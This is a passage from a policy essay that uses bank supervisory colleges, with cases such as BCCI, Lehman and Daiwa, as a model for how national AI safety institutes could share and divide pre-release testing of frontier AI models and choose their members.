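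Once the college exists, A's supervisor runs it. It sends out agendas and papers early enough for each member to choose the right person to attend, records the action points, tracks any follow-up work that members agree on, and keeps the contact list up to date. It also tells the hosts who belongs to each part of the college and informs Harbour of the overall structure. The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person, or partly in person, at least once a year. Between meetings, members use calls, letters, email and secure websites. At least one home supervisor was sending its hosts a quarterly newsletter on the bank's strategy, finances and recent audits, according to surveys the Committee ran in 2011 and 2012.

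The supervisors should share information in both directions. C's supervisor would want to know what methods A's supervisor uses, what it has learned about the subsidiary in C, and whether anything has gone badly wrong at head office. A's supervisor needs to hear from C about anything that could affect the group. The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), another chapter of the draft guidelines, says a supervisor should be ready to explain why it needs the information it requests, which helps the other side send the right material. Members may exchange, for example, risk assessments, stress-test results (estimates of how the bank would cope with a severe downturn), plans for future inspections, and notice of penalties against the bank.

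Supervisors usually set the terms of their cooperation in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which can be a formal document drafted by lawyers or a simple exchange of letters. Most MoUs are between two supervisors, so a college may include members who have no agreement with each other. These members can amend an existing MoU or sign a confidentiality agreement for that college alone. Before signing, each side should confirm that the other really needs the information and can protect it. The Basel Committee also warns from experience that an overly prescriptive MoU may limit supervisors' ability to communicate. If one supervisor asks another for expensive work, such as an investigation, the MoU can specify when they will share the cost.

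A's supervisor also coordinates the college's requests to Harbour, so that the bank does not get four versions of the same questionnaire. The hosts still have direct access to the bank. B's supervisor, for example, questions the subsidiary in B and turns to A's supervisor when local managers cannot supply what it needs. The members agree on feedback for Harbour, which A's supervisor then gives to head office and each host gives to the local operation. The bank may attend some, but not all, meetings to present its plans.

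Joint work is voluntary. Members who take it on should agree on who does what, tell the bank, and decide how much of the result the rest of the college may see. In a joint risk assessment, the home supervisor sets the deadlines for others' contributions, takes their local assessments into account in its view of the group, and reports back afterwards. If some members reach a conclusion in a smaller meeting that affects an absent host supervisor, the home supervisor should tell that host in good time.

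Inspections in a host country need more care, because A's supervisor would be working outside its own jurisdiction. Before visiting the subsidiary in B, it should tell B's supervisor what it intends to examine and why. B's supervisor can go along, and can ask A's supervisor for an undertaking about how it will use what it finds. The Basel Committee lists several ways to divide such an inspection. In one, the two supervisors inspect together, but the host alone handles agreed "sensitive portions" to protect customer confidentiality, and both then evaluate the results. Two AI institutes could divide a test in much the same way if part of it involved classified material.

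### Single, core and variable colleges

Supervisors share less information in large colleges, presumably because they are less open in front of people they hardly know. The Committee says the size of the membership can be "inversely proportional" to the effective sharing of information, but it gives no figures for the effect.

The Committee therefore describes several structures, and the home supervisor chooses among them. The table applies them to Harbour.

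| Structure | Possible members for Harbour | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Single college | A, B, C and D in one group | One common forum for detailed discussion |
| Core college | A and B | The most detailed information, which may include plans for capital and liquidity |
| Universal college, alongside the core | A, B, C and D | Information of wide relevance, such as Harbour's risk profile and how its supervisors work |
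| Variable structures | For example, A and D on lending to companies, or B and C on regional problems | Whatever the home supervisor decides that each group should have |

A single college is the simplest structure and suits a bank with few supervisors, each with a large role. A core and universal college structure keeps detailed discussion among a few supervisors and gives a wider group the general picture. The core can be as small as two supervisors, which amounts to an ordinary bilateral relationship, and even the universal college need not include every host supervisor. Variable structures add groups for a region, a business line or a type of risk, and their memberships can overlap. In a July 2009 survey, the Basel Committee found that different structures worked well for different banks, and that some needed regional groups so that supervisors outside the core could share information.

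Country C is the hardest case for Harbour. Its share of the group's business would place it in the universal college with D, but if hosts are judged by how Harbour's failure would affect them, C has the strongest claim to the detailed plans. The guidance tells A's supervisor to weigh both factors but does not say which should take priority. It suggests that A's supervisor could deal with C's supervisor directly, outside the college. That arrangement would depend on how willing A's supervisor is to continue it.

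Splitting a college also disadvantages members of the outer group, who may learn of a problem only after the core has decided what to do about it. The Committee says the home supervisor should keep all members informed enough to comment even on discussions they do not attend. That standard is demanding, because a member can hardly identify flaws in Harbour's capital plan without knowing its details.

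### Reviewing a bank's risk models together

The joint review of internal models is the part of colleges' work that most resembles testing an AI model, though these models are much simpler than frontier models. A bank uses them to estimate, for instance, how likely its borrowers are to default, and the estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is expensive, so a bank has a reason to prefer a model that makes its loans look safe. A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use a model in setting its capital requirement, and if it operates in several countries, it may need approval from host supervisors as well as its home supervisor.

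Suppose Harbour has built one model for home loans and wants to use it in A, B and C. Without coordination, three supervisors would each ask for the same documents and repeat the same checks, and they might reach three different answers. The Basel Committee has five principles for avoiding this, which together work roughly as follows.

A's supervisor leads the review. It discusses Harbour's plans with the bank's senior managers, sends the plans to the relevant host supervisors, and agrees with them which part of the review each will do. It then draws up a plan for the review and tells the bank what to expect from each supervisor. The college may discuss the draft assessment before it is final. If the home and host supervisors take different approaches, A's supervisor makes the final decision on how the model applies to the group as a whole.

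A's supervisor does not make the final decision on the subsidiaries. B's supervisor has its own legal requirements for the subsidiary in B, and these may prevent it from accepting a model that A's supervisor has approved. But the Committee wants B's supervisor to rely on the work of A's supervisor as far as possible. Where head office built the model and every part of the group uses it in the same way, B's supervisor may choose to rely entirely on A's approval. If the subsidiary in B ran Harbour's shipping business worldwide, B's supervisor might be better placed to lead the review of the shipping model.

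"Complementary testing", as the Committee calls it, is a middle course between relying fully on the home supervisor's review and conducting a separate one. A home supervisor may skip details of how a model works abroad that are too small to matter to the group but can still matter to the host. Suppose Harbour's model, built on data from A, predicts that 1% of home loans will default each year, and Harbour loses 40% of each defaulted loan. On 10 billion of loans in C, the expected loss is 40 million a year. If the true default rate in C is 3%, the expected loss is 120 million. A large group could absorb the extra 80 million, but the subsidiary in C might not have enough capital to do so. C's supervisor would therefore have good reason to check the model against local data, without repeating the rest of A's review. The Committee expects such tests only in "limited or rare cases", mostly for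 significant subsidiaries.

The supervisors can also share the reasoning behind their decisions. The Committee's examples include each supervisor's decision with any conditions attached, the reasons for it, a summary of the work behind it, and relevant parts of inspection reports. A host learns more from this material than from the decision alone. If A's report shows that nobody tested the model on loans like those in C, C's supervisor knows it still has to do that testing.

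Much of this could apply to early access. A frontier model, like Harbour's home-loan model, is a single system that people use in many countries, and several authorities want assurance about it. One institute could lead on the general tests while others ran a few of their own, for example in their own languages or against the kinds of systems that their power companies use. Complementary testing may need to be more common for AI than the Committee expects for banks, since a host that relies on someone else's results has to know that the tests covered its concerns. Bank supervisors also have more leverage than institutes, because a bank needs approval before it can use an internal model to set its capital, whereas most developers can release an AI model without any institute's approval. Even in banking, though, some supervisors do not validate banks' models themselves and leave the main responsibility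 to the banks.

### Who decides

A college generally does not take decisions. The 2010 draft did not include the word "generally". The Committee added it in 2014, with a footnote about colleges that do take decisions, such as those in the EU. Members of an ordinary college can agree that Harbour's home loans in C look too risky, but the college cannot order the bank to act. C's supervisor can raise the subsidiary's capital requirement under C's law, and A's supervisor can act on the group under A's law, but either could also do nothing.

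The Basel Committee says joint work should not imply that a supervisor has delegated its responsibilities. If C's supervisor relied on A's review of the home-loan model and the review was wrong, C's supervisor would still be answerable for the subsidiary in C. A host supervisor would therefore be reckless to let others outvote it on a bank for which it alone must answer at home. A country can also join a college more easily if it keeps all its legal powers. But a college has no way to end a disagreement. If A's supervisor and B's reach different views of Harbour's capital, the Committee encourages them to work hard to reconcile the difference but offers nothing further if they fail.

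The EU has gone further by making its cooperation rules binding on every bank supervisor in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Supervisors in an EU college must try to reach joint decisions by a deadline on certain matters, including how much capital and liquidity a particular bank must have and whether to approve its internal models. If they cannot agree, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, can mediate. The EBA also had to draft technical standards for how colleges operate, and it wrote a template MoU that EU colleges have widely used.

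Suppose A, B and C are in the EU and D is not. A's supervisor thinks Harbour has enough capital, but B's wants the subsidiary in B to hold more. In an ordinary college, each could make its own decision after discussing the matter. In the EU, they would have to try to reach a joint decision by a deadline, and the EBA could mediate if they couldn't agree. The deadline matters as much as the mediation, because without one a supervisor that is content with the present position could keep prolonging the discussion.

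D's supervisor can take part too if the branch is significant and all the EU supervisors in the college agree that D protects confidential information as well as they do. The Basel Committee describes how such outsiders may contribute to the assessment of risk and even to the discussion of a joint decision. D's supervisor would therefore have some influence over the decision without being bound by it, but it would have no right to a seat in the college.

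The joint decision depends on a common body of law and a common agency, and the governments that most want early access to frontier models have neither. American law does not bind AISI, and no agency has authority over both AISI and CAISI. The ordinary college is therefore the more realistic template for sharing tests between them. Parts of the EU version could still be useful without its legal framework. Institutes could agree in advance on a deadline for each to give its view of a model, or on a mediator for disputes over access.

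### When a bank is close to failing

Colleges supervise banks in normal times, while a separate crisis management group brings supervisors together with the other authorities that would have to act if a bank were in serious trouble. These groups exist for the banks whose failure would do the most damage across the world, and for some other important banks. They prepare a resolution plan for how the authorities would deal with the bank if it failed, and in some countries also a recovery plan for how the bank would try to save itself first. Some countries have "resolution colleges", which do similar work for banks without a crisis management group.

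If Harbour had a crisis management group, A's supervisor would decide when to hand over from the college to the group. The Committee admits that the right moment is "not necessarily clear" and depends on the facts at the time. The group may leave out host supervisors that belong to the college. C's supervisor might be one of them, even though C has a great deal to lose, so A's supervisor should tell it how the planning is going and, as far as possible, what the main parts of the plans are.

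If Harbour had no such group, the college itself would write down in advance what each home and host supervisor, central bank, finance ministry and deposit insurer would do in a crisis. A's supervisor would keep an emergency contact list, and members might hold an up-to-date chart of Harbour's companies and its plans for raising money at short notice. The Committee notes that the law may prevent a home supervisor from sharing some information once a crisis has begun, which is a good reason to share as much as possible beforehand.

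## How well supervisory colleges have worked, and where AI differs

Supervisory colleges have a mixed record. In ordinary times they have helped supervisors understand the banks they share, and there is some evidence that cooperation makes banks safer. But supervisors have often kept bad news from each other when a bank was in trouble, which is when host supervisors most need it. AI institutes would face the same temptation, along with some problems that bank supervisors do not have.

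### The BCCI college

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, grew to more than 400 offices in 69 countries and appears to have falsified its accounts from the start. Herring's *BCCI & Barings* explains how the bank's structure stopped any one supervisor from seeing the whole group. A Luxembourg holding company owned two banks, one licensed in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Each had its own auditor, and managers ran both from London.

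Under the Concordat, Luxembourg was responsible for supervising the whole group, but its supervisor had little incentive to do so. BCCI did no banking in Luxembourg, and the country offered the group neither deposit insurance nor emergency loans, so a collapse would have cost Luxembourg little. The supervisor also lacked the resources to monitor a worldwide bank. It urged the Bank of England, then the British supervisor, to take over, because BCCI's real headquarters and largest branch network were in England. The Bank of England refused to supervise the global operations of a bank it had not chartered.

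Instead, BCCI's supervisors improvised a college, which first met in May 1988. They had wanted a better view of the group for some time, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The appointment of Price Waterhouse as the group's sole auditor in late 1987 made this easier. Herring lists the members as the Cayman Islands, France, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Spain, Switzerland and the UK, with the US Federal Reserve as an occasional observer. The college met seven times, and Herring calls it "wholly inadequate" for monitoring BCCI. Other host countries felt that being excluded from its information had added to their residents' losses.

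The college had no leader with a duty to supervise the whole group, and its members did not tell their American counterparts everything they knew. In spring 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about large loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England agreed a rescue with BCCI, the auditors and the government of Abu Dhabi, and kept the findings secret for fear of a run. The Federal Reserve had been asking about BCCI's loans against shares in First American, a Washington bank that BCCI secretly controlled. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate subcommittee's report on the affair, concludes that the Bank of England withheld important information about this lending and so delayed a full American investigation by about eight months, to January 1991. The Federal Reserve also put its own country first. Even when it understood the fraud, it did not seek BCCI's closure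 worldwide, partly because it needed Abu Dhabi to put some $190 million into First American.

The Bank of England moved to close BCCI on 5 July 1991, two weeks after it received a draft report from Price Waterhouse describing massive fraud. A Manhattan prosecutor was also close to an indictment.

The British inquiry, under Lord Justice Bingham, was less critical of the Bank of England than the senators were. It found mistakes but no bad faith or cover-up, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1992). One mistake was that the Bank had relied for too long on Luxembourg to lead. The two inquiries differ over motive, but neither suggests that the college gave its members a full picture in time. One speaker in a Commons debate that November defended the college, saying that the full fraud started to come to light only once BCCI had a single auditor and its supervisors had begun meeting,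 as recorded in Hansard (1992). The timing is right, but the auditor and the prosecutor probably deserve most of the credit.

Modern colleges start from a better position than BCCI's did, because each has a home supervisor that accepts the job of running it. For AI, the BCCI case is most relevant to developers with more than one plausible home country, since each country's authority could leave the other to lead.

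### Lehman Brothers

A host that relies on the home supervisor also has to judge whether that supervisor is competent. Herring (2017), in *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*, describes how European authorities misjudged this before the 2008 crisis. They had long worried about who was overseeing the five largest American investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, and threatened to make them form holding companies in Europe unless a competent authority supervised each group as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had no experience of this work but persuaded the EU that it was competent. In 2004 the banks volunteered for the SEC's new supervision programme. They held more capital than the new rules required and quickly increased their borrowing, although economists dispute how much the rule change contributed.

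During the 2008 crisis, foreign authorities could not predict what the home government would do. Early that year, the creditors of Bear Stearns benefited from a government bailout of nearly $30 billion. Lehman was twice as large and much more complex, so its creditors had reason to expect similar help. In September the authorities sent it to the bankruptcy court instead. The Concordat did not help, because it divides up supervision but does not mention emergency lending or how to wind up a failed bank. Herring says the lack of coordination on these matters aggravated the crisis at various stages.

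Lehman's collapse reflects weak home supervision and poor crisis planning more than a failed college, but it is still a warning against treating another institute's results as equal to one's own. If the AI Office relied on CAISI's tests, it would need both a promise to share the results and evidence that CAISI had the staff and methods to test well. The EU had leverage over the investment banks because they wanted to do business in Europe, but it chose not to use that leverage once the SEC had offered to supervise them.

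### What supervisors said was still going wrong

After the crisis, colleges became normal. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) drew on supervisors' data on 68 banking groups from 20 countries, and on 13 case studies that supervisors presented to one another between April 2014 and January 2015. All but two of the world's systemically important banks had a college, and those two did little business abroad. Supervisors agreed that colleges had improved and gave them a better view of each bank's risks. However, they were judging their own work and had not set out to measure whether individual colleges were effective, so the failings they admitted are more informative than their praise.

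The home supervisor of one very large bank had confidentiality agreements with the host supervisors but was still reluctant to share confidential information with the wider college. Most of what it shared was already public. Several hosts complained that this added very little to their understanding, and the home supervisor later began to share more. At least one case study described authorities that withheld information even though they had signed an MoU. The Committee called such cases rare and concluded that legal agreements may be necessary but do not ensure that authorities share information.

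College membership caused some of the sharpest disagreements between home and host supervisors, though less than before. Several home supervisors told hosts which criteria they used to choose members, but this was not yet widespread. Hosts outside the core college wanted to know what it had discussed, and one home supervisor held breakfast briefings for them. Agendas also arrived late, attendees were sometimes too junior to agree on action or too senior to know the details, and some hosts declined invitations because of the cost.

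The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) found that information-sharing had improved further, but was still hindered by legal limits, a shortage of staff and time, and different expectations among home and host supervisors. Home supervisors were more positive than hosts. When asked about the volume and type of information shared, they more often answered "strongly agree" where hosts answered "agree". The Committee also noted that MoUs are not legally binding or enforceable, and that supervisors hesitated over requests that came without a clear reason.

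Preparing for a crisis was the colleges' weakest area in 2015 and still a problem in 2017. Supervisors found it hard to keep each other informed in an emergency because they had to act quickly and protect confidential information. Most hosts said they made a "limited contribution" or "no contribution" to colleges' crisis discussions, although most also believed they had useful information to offer.

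### Why a home supervisor may keep bad news to itself

In the 1990s, for example, a New York trader at the Japanese bank Daiwa confessed to having hidden losses from unauthorised trades for 11 years. The bank took some time to tell the Japanese authorities, who then waited another two months before telling the Americans, even though both countries were founding members of the Basel Committee.

Herring attributes this kind of delay to fears that a leak could start a run on the bank, or that another supervisor that knew about the problem might act on it and leave the home supervisor with fewer options. The public also tends to judge supervisors by whether banks fail, which encourages them to give a weak bank more time. D'Hulster's *Cross border banking supervision*, written after the financial crisis, similarly traces weak information-sharing to the conflicting incentives of home and host supervisors.

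An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose Harbour Bank has made heavy losses that only its home supervisor, in country A, knows about. A's supervisor sees a 70% chance of a quiet rescue using cash from the bank's subsidiary in country C. If it tells C's supervisor about the losses, C's supervisor will freeze that cash to protect local depositors, making the rescue impossible. Harbour then closes early and in good order, costing A 4 billion and C 1 billion. If A's supervisor keeps quiet and the rescue works, nobody loses anything. If the rescue fails, A loses 10 billion and C, whose cash is gone, loses 9 billion.

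| What A's supervisor does | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells C's supervisor | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Keeps quiet | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 5.7 |

Silence saves A 1 billion and costs C 1.7 billion, so A's supervisor will stay silent if it counts only losses at home, even though telling C would leave the two countries better off overall. An unenforceable MoU does not change these figures. The fear of losing C's cooperation might change them, but if C discovers the silence only when the rescue fails, which happens 30% of the time, that cooperation has to be worth more than about 3.3 billion to A. C's supervisor could also promise a milder response than a freeze. If that cut A's cost of telling from 4 billion to 2.5 billion, A's supervisor would prefer to tell. An agreement about how the host will respond to bad news may therefore achieve more than a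 general promise to share it.

Silence also makes good news less useful. C's supervisor knows that A's would call Harbour sound whether or not it was, so it learns nothing from the assurance. Suppose that freezing the cash saves C 1.7 billion if Harbour is in trouble and costs C 0.5 billion if it is not. C's supervisor should then freeze the cash if it thinks the chance of trouble is above about 23%. If it puts the chance at 10%, it leaves the cash alone, which is a serious mistake when Harbour is in trouble. If rumours raise its estimate to 30%, it freezes the cash, even though there is a 70% chance that Harbour is sound.

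In Holthausen and Rønde's model in *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, each supervisor looks after its own country. Their messages to each other are what economists call "cheap talk", meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot verify them. The supervisors cannot achieve the best possible rule for closing a bank unless their countries' interests are perfectly aligned, but results improve as those interests come closer together. The bank can also spread its investments across countries in a way that helps it avoid closure. In a later version, Rønde and Holthausen find that supervisors close some banks that should stay open and keep open some that should close. Giving the decision to a supranational supervisor can improve it, even if that supervisor has no information of its own.

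No such body exists for AI. But an institute that can run the model itself can check at least part of what the home institute tells it, so a host has good reason to seek some access of its own, even where it trusts the home institute's tests.

### Whether cooperation makes banks safer

The best evidence comes from *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, for which Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022) collected data on cooperation agreements signed by 93 countries. According to the working-paper version, 522 of the 4,278 pairs of these countries, or about 12%, had some kind of agreement by 2013. Where the type was known, about half were supervisory colleges and a third were memoranda of understanding (MoUs) on sharing information and inspecting banks. The rest were MoUs on crisis management or, in a few cases, common supervisors.

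Beck and colleagues then looked at 197 parent banks from 52 home countries between 1995 and 2013. For each bank they calculated the share of its host supervisors that had an agreement with the home supervisor, giving more weight to larger subsidiaries. They compared this share with the bank's Z-score, a measure of how far it is from insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

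A bank has a Z-score of 9 if it earns 1% on its assets, has equity worth 8% of them, and has returns with a standard deviation of 1%. Its returns would have to fall nine standard deviations below normal to wipe out its equity. A rise of one standard deviation in cooperation was associated with a 24% higher Z-score, which would take this bank from 9 to about 11.

That is a large effect, but it was concentrated among the smaller banks in the sample, perhaps because the largest are too complex for supervisors to monitor well. Cooperation also worked better where supervisors were stricter and had better information. Because safer banks might simply come from countries that cooperate more, the economists used similarity in countries' voting at the UN General Assembly to isolate changes in cooperation unrelated to the banks, and the result held. They admit to measurement errors, since they counted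 880 pairs as having no agreement when they had found no information about one. The main estimate also combines all kinds of agreement, so it does not show how much a college adds to an ordinary MoU.

Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner argue that more cooperation is not always better, since its drawbacks are greater when two countries differ widely in their preferences and institutions. Partial cooperation can also move risk elsewhere, which *Cooperation Externalities* attributes to agreements that cover a large bank's worldwide operations only imperfectly. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, they report that global banks shift risk in response to cooperation, though some regulatory policies can limit this.

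The finding about size is discouraging for AI, because frontier developers resemble the largest and most complex banks more than the smaller ones. Institutes that can test models themselves can take more encouragement from the finding about information.

### Where AI starts from

Herring summarises political scientists' findings that countries cooperate more easily when few of them have to agree, they share goals, they expect the same consequences from each policy, they have institutions to build on, and experts have influence at home. Bank supervisors had all five advantages. When the Basel Committee began, its members' countries accounted for roughly 90% of international banking. Central bank governors had been meeting in Basel for decades, and bank supervision was technical enough for politicians to leave much of it to experts.

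Frontier AI meets the first condition, since few countries have frontier developers, but it does worse on the others. The UK tests for loss of control while the classified American process covers only cyber capability, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI. Herring's example from public health suggests that agreement on consequences matters most. All countries wanted to contain epidemics, but they took nearly a century to cooperate fully. They exchanged information early on but could not agree on joint action while they disagreed about what it would achieve. The Network of institutes is likewise still mostly exchanging methods.

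### Presence and powers

A bank usually has a subsidiary or branch in each host country, and the host supervisor can question it. The Basel Committee's *Home-host information sharing for effective Basel II implementation* (2006) distinguishes factual information, such as how a bank plans to calculate its capital, from judgmental information, such as a supervisor's examination report. A host should normally be able to get the facts it needs from or through the local subsidiary, but judgments can come only from another supervisor. An AI developer may have no office in a country where many people use its model, and a country with no users could still be attacked by someone elsewhere using the model. In either case, the country's institute would depend on the developer or the home authority for both facts and judgments.

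In 2017 the Basel Committee said that regulators hosting a foreign bank's smaller entities, such as branches, were often in "the most challenging position" in a crisis. A bank can also do harm in countries where it has no presence. When the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt in June 1974, banks that had sold it $620 million worth of European and Asian currencies were still waiting for their dollars from its correspondent bank in New York. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of leading industrial countries, created the Basel Committee in response.

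The comparison with supervisory colleges still holds when a developer has no local company, but an AI college would need a different design. It would have to choose members partly by how much harm a model could do in their countries, and host regulators would need direct access to the developer, by contract or by law. EU law already provides some of this, because its duties apply to any developer that places a covered model on the EU market.

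CAISI's and AISI's lack of legal powers is a more serious problem. A bank's home supervisor is useful as the head of a college because it can order the bank to hand over information, change its practices or hold more capital. CAISI and AISI have access to models because developers agreed to it. If a developer stops cooperating, a college led by either institute has nothing to share. BCCI's supervisors believed they lacked the authority to make the bank change its structure, and the college could not make up for that.

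National AI institutes cannot yet supervise a developer together as bank supervisors do a bank. A supervisory college has never needed powers of its own, but it needs a member that can get the information. The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a developer, but it did so by using export controls to restrict a model's use, and its officials have no general statutory duty to examine models for other countries' benefit. The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market, but its powers may come too late for a pre-release test. The institutes could still divide work and share results as a college does, as long as developers keep granting access.

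### Speed, dangerous results and released weights

Supervisors often take months to review a bank, and even the core colleges of the largest banks need to meet only once a year. In 2015, the Basel Committee found that information flowed mainly in the periods right before and after meetings. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 gives the US government at most 30 days with a covered model before the model goes to trusted partners, so a college that waited for its next meeting would miss most launches.

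However, a bank can fail faster than a developer can launch a model. The German authorities closed Herstatt at the end of the German business day, which was mid-morning in New York, without consulting their peers abroad. When Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995, securities regulators organising a joint response could not find the responsible authorities in some countries. Supervisors have since drawn up contact lists and agreed on roles in advance, and institutes could do the same before a launch. Speed changes how an AI college is designed, but it also forces the college to regularly share sensitive information quickly, which bank colleges have found hardest.

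Test results for an AI model can be dangerous in themselves. A leaked report on a bank's losses might start a run, but a report on a model might contain a working attack on a power company's software or the missing steps for making a toxin. The harm would fall on people outside the arrangement and could continue long after the developer had fixed the model. A government might also want to use what its regulator learned.

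This difference changes what members share. A conclusion, such as "the model helps beginners with this task", is usually much safer to pass on than the transcript behind it. The Basel Committee's distinction between facts and judgments is useful here because a host could receive the other institute's judgment without the most dangerous facts. But a host that sees only the judgment cannot check it and has little more than the other institute's word for it. The host may need to run a similar test itself, or send someone to read the full results at the other institute.

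A bank supervisor that misses something this year can act on it next year. A developer can likewise correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy, so a college's usual cycle of assessment and correction is of little use.

Colleges may be worthwhile even when harm is permanent, since bank supervisors value them although many losses from bank failures can't be recovered. For published weights, this supports cooperation before release but not continued supervision afterwards. Once the weights are published, any institute can download the model and test it, so access is no longer a problem. An AI college would therefore be most valuable for such a model in the weeks before release, if its developer would take part. A Chinese developer might see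 little reason to join a group led by American or British officials.

### When the home state treats the model as a security asset

Bank supervisors also put their own countries first, as the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve did with BCCI. But a bank's home and host supervisors normally both want it to stay sound, and disagree mainly about who should bear the losses if it fails. A model that can break into computer networks is different, because the home government might gain if the host doesn't know what the model has found. If the home government's intelligence agencies want to use a flaw the model has found in the host's systems, they would lose that advantage by telling the host.

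In the Harbour example, A's supervisor at worst ignored C's loss. If the two countries are rivals, the home government might count the host's loss as a gain, and no confidentiality agreement would then make it share an unwelcome result honestly. Holthausen and Rønde found that cooperation works better when interests are closer, which suggests that a college would do little for rivals. The comparison with banking fails here, at least for cyber capability. The United States and China might still warn each other about accidents that threaten both, but that would need much less than a college.

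Among allies, the difference is one of degree. The United States has an interest in the security of British networks, partly because American companies and agencies depend on them, and it let AISI's early access resume within weeks of the September request. That was a political decision the administration could reverse. The bank data also suggest starting with close allies. Beck and colleagues found that countries were more likely to cooperate, and did so more intensively, when each had more to lose from the other's decisions and when they were more alike. An AI college might start with two or three institutes whose governments already share security information, but that would leave out many countries that use the models.

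## Choosing the members and what each may test

Starting with a few close allies would make an AI college easier to run, but someone has to decide which allies to invite, what each may do with the model and what other countries get. The home supervisor makes these decisions in banking, but a shared secretariat or the developer could make them for AI.

### Who should convene the group

The home authority has a large advantage as convener because foreign institutes cannot test a release candidate for long against its wishes. CAISI also has agreements with the main American developers, which it could build on to ask them to admit more evaluators. But a home authority has its own interests. The Straits Times described a softer stance on international safety work when the White House dropped its September request about AISI. If that stance hardened again, members of a college that CAISI convened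 would have no rule to appeal to.

A developer could convene a group fastest because it owns the model, knows when the release candidate will be ready, and can sign a contract with any institute that its government does not object to. It might also choose capable institutes. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, reports that some developers said they worked with AISI because it did the best work, though this is only an anecdote. But the company would still be choosing its own examiners, and an institute whose next invitation depends on its findings has a reason to soften them. Each developer would also set its own terms, so an institute that tested models from five companies might have to join five different groups.

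A secretariat, a small office that serves all the members, would be more neutral. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares three kinds. If the office rotates among countries, as the G7 presidency does, members share the work and the influence over the agenda, but priorities shift and knowledge is lost at each handover. A fixed office in one country has more continuity, but other members may suspect it of favouring its host. An office inside an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD would have legal immunity, a funding formula and credibility with countries that have no institute. However, such organisations move slowly, and developers might find it harder to provide models through one.

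In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a secretariat with both permanent and rotating members. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the paper before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the US and the UK, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other members would take turns joining them. A secretariat built around those two countries would have struggled to function during the dispute over AISI's access in September 2026, though the proposal looked reasonable when it was published.

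A secretariat could not arrange early access alone, because it would neither own a model nor have power over a company that does. The best solution is probably to divide the work. For each model, the institute in the developer's home country would invite members and negotiate with the developer. A fixed secretariat, in a country without a frontier developer, would publish the membership criteria and log every refusal. It would not need to see the model or the test results, so its host would gain little from running it. For a developer with two plausible home countries, such as Google DeepMind, the members should name the lead institute before the first test.

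### Turning banking criteria into AI criteria

When choosing members, a bank's home supervisor considers how much the host country matters to the bank and how much the bank matters to the country. A country matters to an AI developer because of its market and its power to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses these factors to define "middle powers" as places with no frontier developer but some influence over how companies deploy their models. That influence may persuade a developer to accept a country as a member, but it is a poor reason to show the country dangerous results. A college should therefore choose members by need and by readiness to test.

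One measure of need is how important the model is in the country. The number of users matters, but what they use the model for matters more. A fault could do much more harm where the grid operator relies on the model than where a million people use it to draft emails. Developers know roughly how many users they have in each country, and governments can find out which hospitals, banks and utilities depend on the model.

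A model can also harm a country where nobody uses it, so exposure needs its own score. Exposure to cyber attacks depends on how attractive the country's networks are to attackers and how poorly defended they are. Exposure to biological misuse depends partly on how quickly the health service would notice an outbreak. A designer should count the model's use in infrastructure only under importance, or the same fact would raise both scores.

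Testing skill is harder to measure. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report written largely by Chinese institutions, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. One of their 22 indicators covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and whole-system testing. It includes published red-team results for specific models, tests of AI agents, arrangements for assessment before deployment, and official guidance. Fewer than 40% of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" of this kind. A college could use the same list as a first screen, but it should add a practical test, such as asking each candidate to reproduce a known result on a public model, because a country can publish good guidance without having anyone able to follow it.

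Past experience is a less fair measure of skill than it seems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the Network's three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya annotated responses in Kiswahili in one exercise, and in a later one on AI agents it built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The researchers found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise, or of Canada running one at all, so national income does not fully explain which members ran the models. However, both countries may have chosen their roles.

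A college that judged skill only by past testing would exclude institutes for lacking experience they can get only by taking part. Excluding them might also make the results worse. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the model, lead the work on at least one type of harm, and be free to publish separately. Direct access may be too risky for an unreleased model, but letting Kenya lead the work on phishing in Kiswahili, including the scoring, would create much less risk.

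The last criterion is security. An institute with excellent testers can still leak what it learns, so the convener should check staff vetting, the separation of test computers from office networks, and logs of who opened what. The right standard depends on the access an institute wants. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) used expert workshops to develop an Access–Risk Matrix for outside evaluators of closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. A college could similarly set stricter security requirements for deeper access.

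### Core, associate and observer members

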